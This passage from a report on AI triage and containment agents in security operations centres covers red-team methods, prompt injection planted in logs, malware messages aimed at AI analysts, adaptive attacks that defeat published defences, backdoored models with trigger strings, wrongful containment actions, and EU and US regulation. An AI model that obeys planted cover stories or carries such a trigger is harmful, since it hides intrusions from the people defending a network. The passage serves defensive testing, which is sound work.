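Monitoring measures how a tool handles ordinary work, and seeded alerts test it against attacks that staff already know how to simulate. A red team, with the deployer's permission, looks for weaknesses that nobody at the deployer has thought of, as real attackers do. *From Promise to Peril* (Abuadbba, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) describes breaking in as only a means to the red team's goal of testing the defences and giving feedback that improves them.

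In a conventional penetration test, the testers succeed if, for example, they steal a password or take control of a server, but an AI tool can fail without any such breach. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, propose counting an attack as successful when a realistic attacker can make the AI defeat a stated purpose of the system. Mistakes that no attacker provoked don't count. In one of their examples, a SOC assistant retrieves a document that an attacker has planted, follows the instructions in it and downgrades a serious incident. The incident never reaches an analyst, even though nobody has broken into the SOC's systems.

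### Testing the whole system

Red-team exercises need to test more than the model, because other parts of the system may stop an attack that fools the model or let through an attack that doesn't. An exercise against the example firm's triage agent would cover five parts.

| Part | What the red team tries to do |
|---|---|
| Model | Make it follow instructions planted in a log or an email |
| Data sources | Keep evidence out of the logs that the agent searches |
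| Permissions | Get the agent to use its access for something outside its job |
| Reviewers | Get an analyst to close a real attack that the agent has described misleadingly |
| Audit log | Leave too little evidence for an investigator to reconstruct the attack |

The team should also look for activity that nobody monitors. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), the evaluation group METR reported coverage gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. OpenAI has since extended that monitoring to more training runs and evaluations.

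### The steps of an exercise

The team begins with a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they can reach and what they want. The firm's imagined attacker controls one employee's laptop and wants the agent to dismiss the resulting alerts. This attacker can choose file names, commands and the text of emails, but can't edit the agent's prompt. The firm also needs to define failure precisely. Allahbakhsh and colleagues suggest that a SOC assistant fails if it downgrades or closes a serious incident without an analyst's confirmation.

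The firm then sets the scope and safety rules. It might limit the team to two spare laptops and a copy of the payment server, forbid the use of real passwords, and name someone who can stop the exercise at any time. The SOC manager knows the dates but the analysts don't, because they would check more carefully than usual if they expected a test. The team records everything it does in a place the agent can't read, so the firm can distinguish the test from any real attack that week and delete anything the agent learned from the test.

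The team then runs its attacks without any manipulation to get a baseline. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, had language models triage alerts in a simulated company network modelled on what Google has published about its own. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small model, dismissed 19 of 46 attacks without planted text and about 15 more with it. A team that skipped the baseline would have attributed all of the roughly 34 dismissals to the planted text, more than twice its real effect.

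The team repeats each attack, because the same attack may fail against a language model once and succeed the next time. If an attack fails ten times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%. The team records the system version, the permissions, the planted text and the number of attempts so that others can repeat the attack.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues suggest three levels of severity: low for a wrong but harmless output, medium for one that misleads a user but is reversible, and high for one that causes an unauthorised action or a delayed response. The rating also depends on the other controls. If the agent dismisses one alert about an intruder but escalates another a minute later, the firm has lost only a minute. The team should therefore follow each simulated attack to its end instead of counting dismissed alerts.

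The best repair is often to narrow the agent's permissions rather than add a warning to its prompt. If planted text makes the agent dismiss an alert about an administrator's account, the firm can take away the agent's permission to dismiss such alerts. In the retest, the team repeats the original attack, tries variations on it and reruns a batch of harmless alerts.

### Instructions planted in logs

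An attacker can plant text in a log without special access. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) gives the example of cloud storage, where whoever requests a file chooses the name in the request and the provider copies that name into the log. Decoy files, which defenders leave out to attract intruders, increase the risk because an intruder who suspects a decoy can plant text there for the defender's tool to read.

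In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how well planting text in logs works against gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They invented log entries for 120 attacks and planted text in one field of each. They tried four kinds of text, four levels of defence and three tasks: classifying the entry, summarising it and recommending a response.

Blunt orders to ignore previous instructions never got the model to classify an attack as harmless. False claims of authority succeeded for 68% of attacks with no defence, and for 15% when the prompt marked every field as untrusted data. The rate rose to 33% when the researchers also restricted the model to a fixed list of answers. Summaries were the most vulnerable. With no defence, text that imitated the end of the log entry and then gave a verdict corrupted 96% of them. Most of the corrupted summaries left out the attack or played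 it down without calling the activity harmless, so a monitor that looked only for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them.

The strongest defence reduced the attack success rate, averaged over all tasks and kinds of text, from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8%. But an attacker can choose the most effective kind of text, which still succeeded 38% of the time against that defence, so a deployer should plan for the 38% rate.

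Newer models resist crude instructions better. In Canale's tests, fixed instructions of this sort made flash-lite dismiss one attack and Google's Gemini 4 none.

### Malware that addresses AI analysts

Malware authors have begun to try the same thing. In early June 2025, someone anonymously uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal that contained a message for any AI that examined it. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that the message told the AI to forget its instructions and answer that it had found no malware. The researchers gave the program to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with the analysis. The program looked unfinished, and the researchers could only guess why its author had included the message.

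SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a more serious attempt from a year later, a Mac program that steals browser data and stored passwords. The company attributes it with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. The program contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as expired sessions and full disks. These messages imitate the format in which an AI analysis tool receives its instructions, and seem designed to make the tool abandon the analysis. SentinelLABS doesn't report whether they work on any real product.

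These messages are meant to stop the model from reaching a verdict, a failure that a red team could easily overlook. If the firm's software treats an abandoned analysis as "nothing found", the attacker succeeds without persuading the model that the file is safe. The team should make the analysis fail on purpose and check that the file then goes to a person.

An attacker can also evade a classifier without addressing any text to it. Canale tested one that was almost perfect at separating malware from harmless programs built with programming tools represented in its training data. When the harmless programs were built with tools absent from that data, the classifier couldn't detect any malware without also flagging more than 1% of the harmless programs. It had apparently learned to recognise the tools rather than malicious code. A red team would look for shortcuts like this, because an attacker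 could probably exploit them by building malware with tools that the classifier associates with harmless software.

### Hijacking a penetration-testing agent

Some AI security tools attack systems on their owner's behalf to find weaknesses. These tools are attractive targets because they run commands, hold access keys and routinely read replies from untrusted machines.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested an open-source AI security agent called CAI. They had it examine a web server they controlled, whose pages contained instructions meant to make the agent give the server's owner control of the tester's computer. They wrote 14 versions of the attack and tried each ten times. The attack succeeded in 128 of 140 attempts (91%), after about 20 seconds on average.

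They then added several layers of defence. The agent ran inside a sealed-off environment, filters searched the server's replies for suspicious patterns, and another check blocked scripts that contained disguised commands. With these defences in place, none of the 140 attempts succeeded.

The result of 0 in 140 is good evidence that the defence stops these 14 attacks, but weaker evidence that it would stop others. The same researchers wrote the attacks and the defence, and one filter looks for a phrase that appears in several of the test attacks. An attacker who saw the filter, which anyone can do with open-source software, would choose different words. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning themselves call such protection fragile, since each new ability of a model may open another way in. The sealed-off environment is probably the most durable layer because it limits the damage even when the agent obeys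 the attacker.

### Flooding, corrupted memory and provoked containment

An attacker can hide one alert among thousands. Canale replayed events faster than the detection system could process them, which shows what such a flood might do. When the system queued every event, it missed no attacks but fell hours or days behind. When it discarded the excess, the delay stayed at about a minute, but some of the discarded events were attacks. Skipping the least useful logs, which made up 14% of all events, worked better until the remaining events also arrived faster than the system could process them.

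Analysts have less spare capacity than software. A red team that caused 200 extra escalations in a day would add about 17 hours to the example firm's 26 hours of reviewing, and could then see which alerts the analysts left unread. A flood of 100,000 alerts would also cost about $11,000, at AIDA's 11 cents per alert.

Natanzi and Tang point out that planted instructions can persist in an agent's stored memory and affect later work unrelated to the original message. The firm's agent stores 212 corrections by analysts. An attacker might send harmless but odd-looking emails, wait for an analyst to mark them as safe, and later send a malicious one that resembles them. The red team can add a false correction to a copy of the agent, count how many later verdicts change, and measure how long staff take to find and delete the correction.

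An attacker may want a containment agent to act. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) gave four models 40 simulated incidents each and let them isolate computers, block web domains and reset accounts. The models took one of these actions against something legitimate in 45% to 82.5% of the incidents. They also identified the real threat whenever they acted, so they would have scored very well on a test of detection alone.

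The most effective planted text in Barnes's study, which fitted the details of the incident, influenced the models' actions 15% to 25% of the time, compared with at most 7% for crude orders. Most of the wrongful containment must therefore have had another cause. A likely one is that the models acted without checking, since they had looked up trustworthy evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their containment actions. This can't be confirmed from the study because every incident included planted text, and the models date from 2025. Still, a red team should test a containment agent with false evidence as well as planted instructions.

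### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Most published defences against prompt injection have been tested on a fixed set of attacks, which can make them look much more secure than they are. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker writes some text, sees how the system responds, keeps whatever came closest to working and tries again. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most of them had found success rates near zero.

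| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

Separate filters that look for injections did little better. Three of the four the group tested failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Many of the successful injections read like ordinary office policy, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate text.

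None of the 12 defences was designed for a SOC. Unlike an intruder, the attackers could try as often as they liked, and against the filters they saw a confidence score after each attempt. The 90% figure therefore isn't a forecast for triage agents, but it does show that a 1% result on a fixed test is almost no guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

Canale's study, published in November 2026, made the same comparison for alert triage, with an attacker in a more realistic position. A second model wrote text for the fields that an intruder controls. After each attempt, it received only the triage model's decision on whether to dismiss the alert, then tried again.

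| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks dismissed with no planted text | 19 of 46 | 4 of 28 |
| Share of the others dismissed at the first attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Share dismissed after all attempts | 56% (up to eight) | 17% (up to four) |
| Share dismissed when a fixed rule limits the model | 30% | 8% |

The rule in the last row let the model dismiss an alert only if its confidence was at least 90% and separate software had not rated the risk as very high. This rule roughly halved the attacker's success with both models.

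The texts that worked were cover stories, such as a claim that the activity was authorised maintenance. Developers often tell a model to treat everything in a log as data, but the model still has to decide whether to believe an explanation it finds there. The better defence is to have the agent check the story against a source the intruder can't edit, such as the firm's maintenance calendar.

The stronger model did much better, and further improvement is likely, but attackers are improving too. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes GPT-Red, a method that trains an attacking model against a defending one to make the defender more robust. The paper also cites a public competition run by Gray Swan in which people got past the defences of leading models.

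### Low success rates and clean results

Suppose a planted text fools an agent only 2% of the time. If each attempt is independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is

0.98¹⁰⁰ = 13%

so at least one succeeds with a probability of 87%. An attacker would have an even chance after only 35 attempts.

Real attempts aren't fully independent. If flash-lite's 22% rate had applied independently to each attempt, Canale's attacker would have succeeded within eight tries in 86% of cases instead of 56%. This is presumably because some attacks are hard to explain away even with a good story.

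Failed attempts can also expose the attacker. At the example firm, a failed attempt sends the alert to an analyst, who recognises a real attack about 90% of the time. An intruder with a 2% chance of success per attempt would therefore succeed before an analyst noticed in only about one in 45 intrusions. Chatbots lack this protection because people can usually question them repeatedly without consequences. However, an attacker can get around it by buying the same product, or setting up a similar model, and practising there. If the text that worked in practice also works on the firm's agent, the attacker succeeds on the first attempt there, without an earlier failure to alert an analyst.

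A red-team exercise in which every attack fails doesn't show how often an adaptive attacker would succeed. If a red team makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail, the rule of three suggests a success rate below 1% for attempts of that kind. But an adaptive attacker looks for attacks that work rather than picking at random from the red team's list. For example, Spotlighting, a defense against prompt injection, failed about 1% of the time against one set of attacks and more than 95% of the time against another.

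The exercise may also have failed for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for making agents resist injection, reports an automated adaptive attack on its own system. The attacking software got no useful feedback, so it could not improve its attacks. The paper rightly does not count this as a success for the defence and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Security practices in AI development* that no amount of testing and repair can guarantee safety, because testers can only sample a model's possible inputs. They also note that "red teaming" has no agreed definition. A deployer that reads "passed red-team testing" in a sales brochure should ask who attacked the tool, for how long and with what access.

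Testing can't rule out a successful injection, so the rest of the system has to limit the damage one can do. Approval gates and narrow permissions help, as does keeping some decisions away from the model. In Canale's complete system, fixed rules sent 102 of the 127 detected attacks to analysts regardless of the model's verdict. The adaptive attacker targeted seven of the other 25. It got two alerts dismissed but hid none of the attacks, because each of them had raised another alert that the attacker couldn't influence. With only seven attacks tested, the true rate of hidden attacks could still be as high as 35%.

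### When to run an exercise

Changes to the tool should trigger their own red-team tests. An annual exercise is easy to budget for, but the tool may change the week after it. If changes occur at random through the year, they go untested for an average of six months.

| Trigger | What to test |
|---|---|
| New model | All earlier findings, and several days of new attacks |
| New tool or data source | Instructions planted in whatever it returns |
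| New permission | Ways to make the agent misuse it |
| Newly published attack method | A version adapted to the deployer's own tool, within days |
| A year without a full exercise | The whole system, including the reviewers |

A new model needs testing even if it scores better than the old one. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes a scenario in which a security team adopts a modified version of its usual model because it did better on a security benchmark. Whoever modified it had trained it to dismiss any alert containing a certain string. Replaying old attacks wouldn't reveal this, since none of them would contain the string. A red team probably wouldn't guess the string either, so the security team also needs to know who made the model.

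The tool is worth red-teaming again whenever it gains a new permission, even if the model stays the same, because a prompt injection that could previously only produce a misleading summary might now disconnect a server. The yearly exercise is still worth keeping, since many small changes can together create a weakness even if none of them triggers a test.

### People and automated attackers

Automated attacks are cheap enough to run every night. *PISmith* (2026) trains an attacking model by trial and error. It needed 32,000 queries, including those used in training, to attack one defended model on 13 sets of tests. Three methods without training needed between 74,460 and 194,140 queries. At 11 cents each, 32,000 queries would cost about $3,500, less than a team of specialists would charge for a week.

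People still find attacks that software misses. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of tests, the participants together broke every defence, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favours people, since hundreds of them worked on the same problems and only one had to succeed. But people can also do things that most automated attacks don't attempt, such as phoning an analyst to back up a cover story.

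The firm might use software to run known attacks and variations of them against the tool every night, and hire two people to attack it for two weeks a year and after major changes. The two weeks would take 160 hours of their time, about as much as the firm's analysts spend on escalations in six days. The testers should get full details of the defences, as Nasr and colleagues recommend, because real attackers have more time to work them out.

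### Turning a finding into a regression test

A regression test checks that an old fault hasn't come back. Suppose the red team finds that a planted file name makes the firm's agent dismiss an alert in 6 of 20 runs. The firm saves the alert, the file name, the logs the agent searched and the manifest of the version that failed. It also records that the alert must reach an analyst for the test to pass. The test shouldn't require particular wording, because the next model will phrase its reports differently.

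One run isn't enough to test the repair, because the unrepaired agent would pass a single run 70% of the time. If the repaired agent passes all 20 runs, the repair has almost certainly helped, since an attack that still worked 30% of the time would have less than a one in a thousand chance of failing 20 times in a row. The attack's true success rate could still be as high as 14%, however, and the firm would need about 300 clean runs to show that it is below 1%.

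The test should include variations on the file name and harmless alerts with similar file names. The red team should withhold some of the variations from the engineers who make the repair. Otherwise, the engineers may unintentionally fix only the examples they have seen.

The firm can then run the test before every release and every night between releases. Canale used simulated attacks this way, comparing the main results from a newly generated network with reference values and treating a difference of more than three standard deviations as a warning.

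Old tests gradually become less useful for measuring safety. Pandey and Bhujang built a simple simulator from earlier research, and it predicted that blunt orders would fool an undefended model 92% of the time, but the real rate was zero. A modern agent would get a perfect score on a test set full of such attacks. The firm should keep the old tests, since a new model might bring back an old weakness, but report their results separately from those of new attacks.

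The collection also needs protection because it contains attacks that once worked. If someone pastes one into an ordinary incident ticket, the triage agent could read the attack again when it searches old tickets for similar cases.

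## What laws and official guidance require

Most organisations that apply these five controls to an AI security tool do so by choice. The law requires parts of them only for certain tools and industries, and the most detailed official guidance is voluntary. Guidance can gain legal force indirectly, for example when a customer writes it into a contract or a court uses it to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

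### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the broadest binding law on AI. Its heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as "high-risk", and it divides these duties between the provider and the deployer.

| Subject | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Build the system so that it logs events automatically throughout its life | None under this article |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Design the system so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Give the job to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it |
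| Log retention (Articles 19 and 26) | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | The same |
| Use (Articles 13 and 26) | Supply instructions | Follow them, monitor the system, and suspend it and report if it appears dangerous |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, under a written plan | Pass relevant information to the provider |

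Article 12 requires a security tool's log to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to support monitoring by both parties. It doesn't prescribe the log's fields. The sample record of the example firm's dismissed alert goes well beyond that minimum by including the raw search results and the name of the approval rule.

Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people overseeing the system to remain aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency the article calls automation bias. Awareness may not help much, though. The analysts in Microsoft's trial often accepted the AI's mistakes even though they knew they were reading an AI's verdicts.

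The Act's six-month minimum is too short a retention period for security work. Wei and colleagues cite an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. If a breach lasted that long, a deployer could, under the Act, delete the record of the original mistake about two months before the breach was contained. Other EU or national laws may require longer retention.

### When the duties begin

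Nobody has to meet these high-risk duties yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), informally the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected.

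The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Article 72 is outside those sections, so it formally applies already, but it concerns only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems do not apply yet. The Commission no longer has to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, it must instead publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, which leaves providers of stand-alone systems three months to use it.

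A system already on the market can remain exempt from the new duties for longer, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that all of them apply if the system's design changes significantly after the cut-off date. This matters for tools that change every few weeks. A provider that keeps version manifests can show what changed and when, although lawyers may still disagree about whether a new model is a significant design change.

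Two duties already in force cover ordinary security tools. Every provider and deployer must support AI literacy among the staff who use its systems, whereas the original duty was to ensure it. Developers of general-purpose models must give technical documentation to companies that build products on them. This entitles the maker of a triage agent to the documentation, but not the SOC that buys the agent.

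### Which security tools are high-risk

A tool can be high-risk because of its role in a regulated product or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The listed uses include safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. Recitals help courts interpret a law but aren't binding by themselves.

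The 2026 amendment strengthens the exclusion by narrowing the definition of a safety component. Under its recital 7, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, and automation and efficiency don't count as safety functions.

A water company might use two AI tools. The first, a triage agent, investigates alerts about logins and network traffic and decides which ones an analyst should see. It isn't high-risk, even though the water supply is critical infrastructure, because its only purpose is cybersecurity. The second tool monitors water pressure as well as network traffic, and closes valves before a pipe bursts, whether the cause is an intruder or a worn part. This tool is high-risk because it also has a safety purpose, and recital 55 gives water pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component.

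A containment agent that can disconnect the company's pump controllers is harder to classify. It probably doesn't count as high-risk, because its purpose is security, but disconnecting the controllers by mistake could cut off a town's water. Deployers should therefore decide which actions need approval based on the harm a mistake could do, as Zeltser's matrix does, rather than on the tool's legal category.

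The answer may be different for AI inside regulated products. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* reports that under the Commission's draft guidance, the AI in such a product can be high-risk because of how it could realistically fail, whatever its stated purpose. A security component that could stop an infusion pump by mistake might therefore be high-risk. Under the draft, providers of multi-purpose systems should also exclude high-risk uses consistently in their documentation, marketing and contracts if they want to avoid the heavier duties.

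Employee monitoring is probably the most common way for a security product to become high-risk. Annex III covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, and recital 55 does not exclude such tools, because it deals only with critical infrastructure. A tool that scores each employee's likelihood of stealing data and sends the ranking to the personnel department would probably be high-risk. A SOC that used an ordinary triage agent this way would take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

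### Network security and financial firms

Two other EU laws already apply, whether or not a tool is high-risk. NIS2, a directive that works through national legislation, covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. DORA, a regulation on digital resilience, covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, and replaces the equivalent NIS2 rules for them.

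| | NIS2 | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Must approve and oversee security measures and take training, and can be liable for failures | Bears ultimate responsibility for technology risk |
| First report of a serious incident | Within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | Within 4 hours of classing it as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it |
| Outside suppliers | The organisation must manage the security risks they bring | The firm stays fully responsible, and contracts for important functions need audit rights and exit plans |

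A bank may have to report an outage even if no attacker caused it, for example if its containment agent wrongly disconnects a payment server and stops card payments for an afternoon. The bank would then have hours to work out whether an intruder or its own tool was responsible, which is a good reason to make the audit log quick to search. DORA also requires larger financial firms to undergo a red-team test of their live systems at least every three years, which is far too infrequent for a tool whose model changes every few months.

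The United States passed an incident-reporting law for critical infrastructure in 2022, but the rules to implement it were still pending in September 2026. Poireault (2026) reports in *US* that the rules were expected soon but that key details were uncertain. For now, American deployers rely heavily on voluntary guidance.

### Three official texts

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the general security framework of NIST, the US standards agency, to AI. The profile (IR 8596) is a preliminary draft. NIST took comments on it until 30 January 2026 and held a workshop that month to inform the next draft. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists themes participants raised, including inconsistent terminology and ideas for more specific,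 risk-based guidance.

The profile's "Defend" part, which covers AI-enabled defence, mostly lists opportunities, such as sorting alerts, locking down systems automatically, writing incident reports and having several agents check one another. It also sensibly advises organisations to keep evaluating whether the technology is mature enough for their needs, but it gives SOC managers no guidance on how many alerts to seed or when to require approval.

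*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* is more practical. ASD's ACSC, Australia's cyber security centre, wrote it with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, and CISA announced its release on 1 May 2026. In one of its scenarios, an agent that installs software patches has broad permission to change files. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

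The third text is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October. It uses "SI" (super intelligence) where most people would write "AI". The agencies wrote its ten practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but say they may also suit deployers. In its announcement, NSA (2026) urges every organisation that uses such systems to adopt the practices.

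| Control | Megas and colleagues | ASD's ACSC and partners | NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human verification | AI supports human analysts | A person approves high-impact actions, and people, not the agent, decide which actions those are | A written policy sets responses in advance, with ways to stop an agent quickly |
| Audit logs | Log records feed continuous monitoring | Agents can't write to logs | Staff collect, keep and analyse evidence |
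| Version tracking | Configuration management | Rollback to a known good version, and an approved list of tools and their versions | Clean baselines for recovery |
| Monitoring | Continuous monitoring | Several independent systems compare agents' reports with the logs | Staff also test and protect the monitoring itself |
| Red-teaming | Tests and exercises lead to improvements | Regular exercises aimed at agents' behaviour | People and AI attack the controls before anyone relies on them |

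The three texts agree on most of the basics, but the May guidance conflicts with how SOCs already use agents. The agencies that issued it say organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A triage agent reads employees' email, and its mistakes can let an intruder stay for months, so an organisation that followed the guidance literally would have to switch it off. The guidance also gives detailed advice on approving high-impact actions, which suggests that the agencies expect some organisations to go further. Deployers should probably read the restriction as a starting point for new agents.

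The May and October texts also concentrate on agents that do too much. The May guidance lists system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records as examples of actions needing approval. The October text defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that break its operator's rules. The Philadelphia police tip would arguably fit that definition. But a triage agent does its worst damage by wrongly closing an alert, which it has permission to do. Seeded alerts and checks of dismissed alerts are more useful against that failure than anything in the table's first row.

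Prompt injection doesn't count as a control incident either, because the October text treats an agent that obeys an attacker as following instructions. A deployer that used this definition in its own incident reports would leave out the attacks its red team spends the most time on, so it should add them, along with ordinary missed attacks.

Some of the advice also lacks evidence. The May guidance recommends having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes and using redundant agents to check each other's work. But in the experiment by Tsegai and colleagues, a majority vote among three AI investigations missed more attacks than a single investigation. Agents built on the same model may repeat each other's mistakes, so a deployer should test such an arrangement on known attacks before counting it as a safeguard.

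### Who answers for a shared mistake

Suppose an intruder steals customer data from the example firm. The provider had replaced the triage agent's model without notice, and the new model's report understated the evidence. Managers had cut the time allowed for each escalation to three minutes. An analyst read the report and closed the alert.

A firm covered by NIS2 or DORA answers to the regulator, and its management is responsible for how the firm handled the risk, even if it bought the tool from an outside provider. Customers will also usually turn to the firm first, since it held their data and they have no contract with the provider.

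The provider's liability to the firm depends mainly on their contract. If the contract required notice of model changes, the firm has a claim, though it is often capped well below the cost of a breach. If it didn't, the firm may have no claim. New EU product liability rules treat software as a product if it goes on sale after 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim, for injury and for damage to private property or data. The rules wouldn't compensate the firm for lost sales.

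The analyst normally answers only to the employer. If three minutes was too short to check the report, blaming the analyst would be unfair, and the next person on shift would still have too little time. For a high-risk system, Article 26 would require the deployer to give its reviewers the training, authority and support they need, which is a good standard for other tools too.

Holding each party responsible for what it controlled is a workable principle. The provider controlled the model and could have warned its customers. The firm chose the permissions, the dismissal threshold and the staffing, and it could have tested the new version if it had known about it. The analyst controlled one judgement, based on the evidence in the report. The firm can divide responsibility this way only if its records preserve the version, the settings and what the analyst saw.

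Official bodies have not settled who is responsible for the errors of AI security tools. The May guidance tells organisations to name who is accountable for errors and to define legal accountability in their policies. It also recommends CAST, a method of accident analysis that looks for causes in the whole system instead of a single culprit. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 400 participants, still lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work. Until that changes, the contract is the best place to settle these responsibilities, before anything goes wrong.

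### Firmer duties and their cost

The argument for firmer duties is that deployers can't find out some things for themselves. A provider knows when it has changed a model or when its logs have a gap, but it may prefer not to tell customers. Microsoft had no plans to tell customers about the gap in Copilot's audit log, and some hosting companies wouldn't explain suspected changes to their models. A large bank can demand disclosure in its contract, but a small water utility has little bargaining power. The organisations that most need guidance, such as those that use AI for security work without a policy, also benefit least from it when it is voluntary.

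The opposing argument is that paperwork can displace real checking. If an auditor persuaded the example firm to have analysts spend two minutes writing a justification for each of the 313 escalations they review daily, the writing would take more than ten hours a day. Unless the firm hired more analysts, the time left to examine each alert would fall from five minutes to three, and the reviews would get worse even though the records looked better. A deployer could document a trained reviewer, a stop button and six months of logs without measuring how many attacks the reviewer misses.

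Each argument is right about a different duty. If providers had to tell customers about new versions and logging faults, they would send one message for each event, and deployers would get information they can't reliably get any other way. Requiring analysts to explain every decision would add more than a full-time shift of work each day at the example firm. Lawmakers should favour duties whose results someone can test, such as whether a known action appears in the log or how many seeded attacks reach an analyst.

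## One fault traced through all five controls

The firm and the failure in this section are invented, but providers do redirect model names. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI pointed its name "chat-latest" at a newer model, as customers who use such a name should expect. A day later, Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a specific version only eight weeks old, with Gemini 3.8 Flash. On Google's cloud platform, by contrast, a request for a retired model typically returns an error, according to Google, so the customer notices the change.

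### The fault and the alarm

At 09:00 on Monday 23 November 2026, the firm's provider redirects the name of the September snapshot to a newer model. Nobody at the firm knows, so nobody replays old attacks through the new model or runs it in shadow mode. The triage agent's detection rate falls from 96% to 90%, and missed attacks rise from 0.6 to 1.5 a day.

Service health stays normal. The agent escalates 312 alerts a day instead of 313, and reviewers confirm about 12 attacks a day instead of 13, differences too small to stand out.

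At 08:00 the following Monday, the monitoring software reports that the agent missed 10 of the week's 100 seeded alerts, above the alarm threshold of eight. An agent that still caught 96% would miss 10 or more in fewer than one week in a hundred. The detection lead orders another 100 seeded alerts, as the firm's plan requires, and searches the audit log without waiting for the result.

### Dating the change

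The manifest still lists the September snapshot, because the firm changed nothing. But the log also records the model name that the provider returns with each answer, and a search of a few minutes shows that this name changed at 09:00 on 23 November.

Not every service returns a useful name. AWS's *ModelAlias* documents a field for the model that an alias resolved to. That is the value to log, because the alias would look the same before and after the switch.

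A provider can also switch models for individual requests, which would be harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warns that if automatic checks mistake security work for misuse, requests may go to GPT-5.2 instead. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), the switch is visible in the model field of the response logs. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would continue to downgrade some requests, partly to keep customers from building competing AI systems. A triage agent affected by a misuse filter might get the weaker model for the alerts that most resemble attacks. Its log would then show two models alternating all week, with no single date to investigate.

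### Rolling back

At 09:00 the detection lead switches the agent back to the September snapshot, which the firm's contract keeps available under a separate name for six months. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. For preview models the notice can be as short as two weeks, about the time the firm would need for a useful shadow run. Without the old snapshot, the firm would have to send its most sensitive alerts to people while it replayed known attacks through whatever models were still available.

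The detection lead doesn't yet know why the newer model does worse, but doesn't need to find out before acting. During its 2025 faults, Anthropic reversed a change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers never managed to reproduce the bug on that model.

A partial rollback would keep the newer model for most alerts and send only the riskiest to the old one. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tested this with small models on maths and programming questions, sending 10% of requests to the old model. Only one of the three examples it discusses showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. Returning to the old model also loses answers that the new one gets right, which limits the benefit. The firm has no tested way to pick the riskiest alerts, so a full rollback is the better choice.

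The SOC manager also withdraws the agent's permission to dismiss alerts about payment servers and administrators' accounts. If these make up 5% of its dismissals, analysts get 134 more alerts a day, or about 11 hours of extra work, which the firm can't sustain for long.

### Recovering the missed attacks

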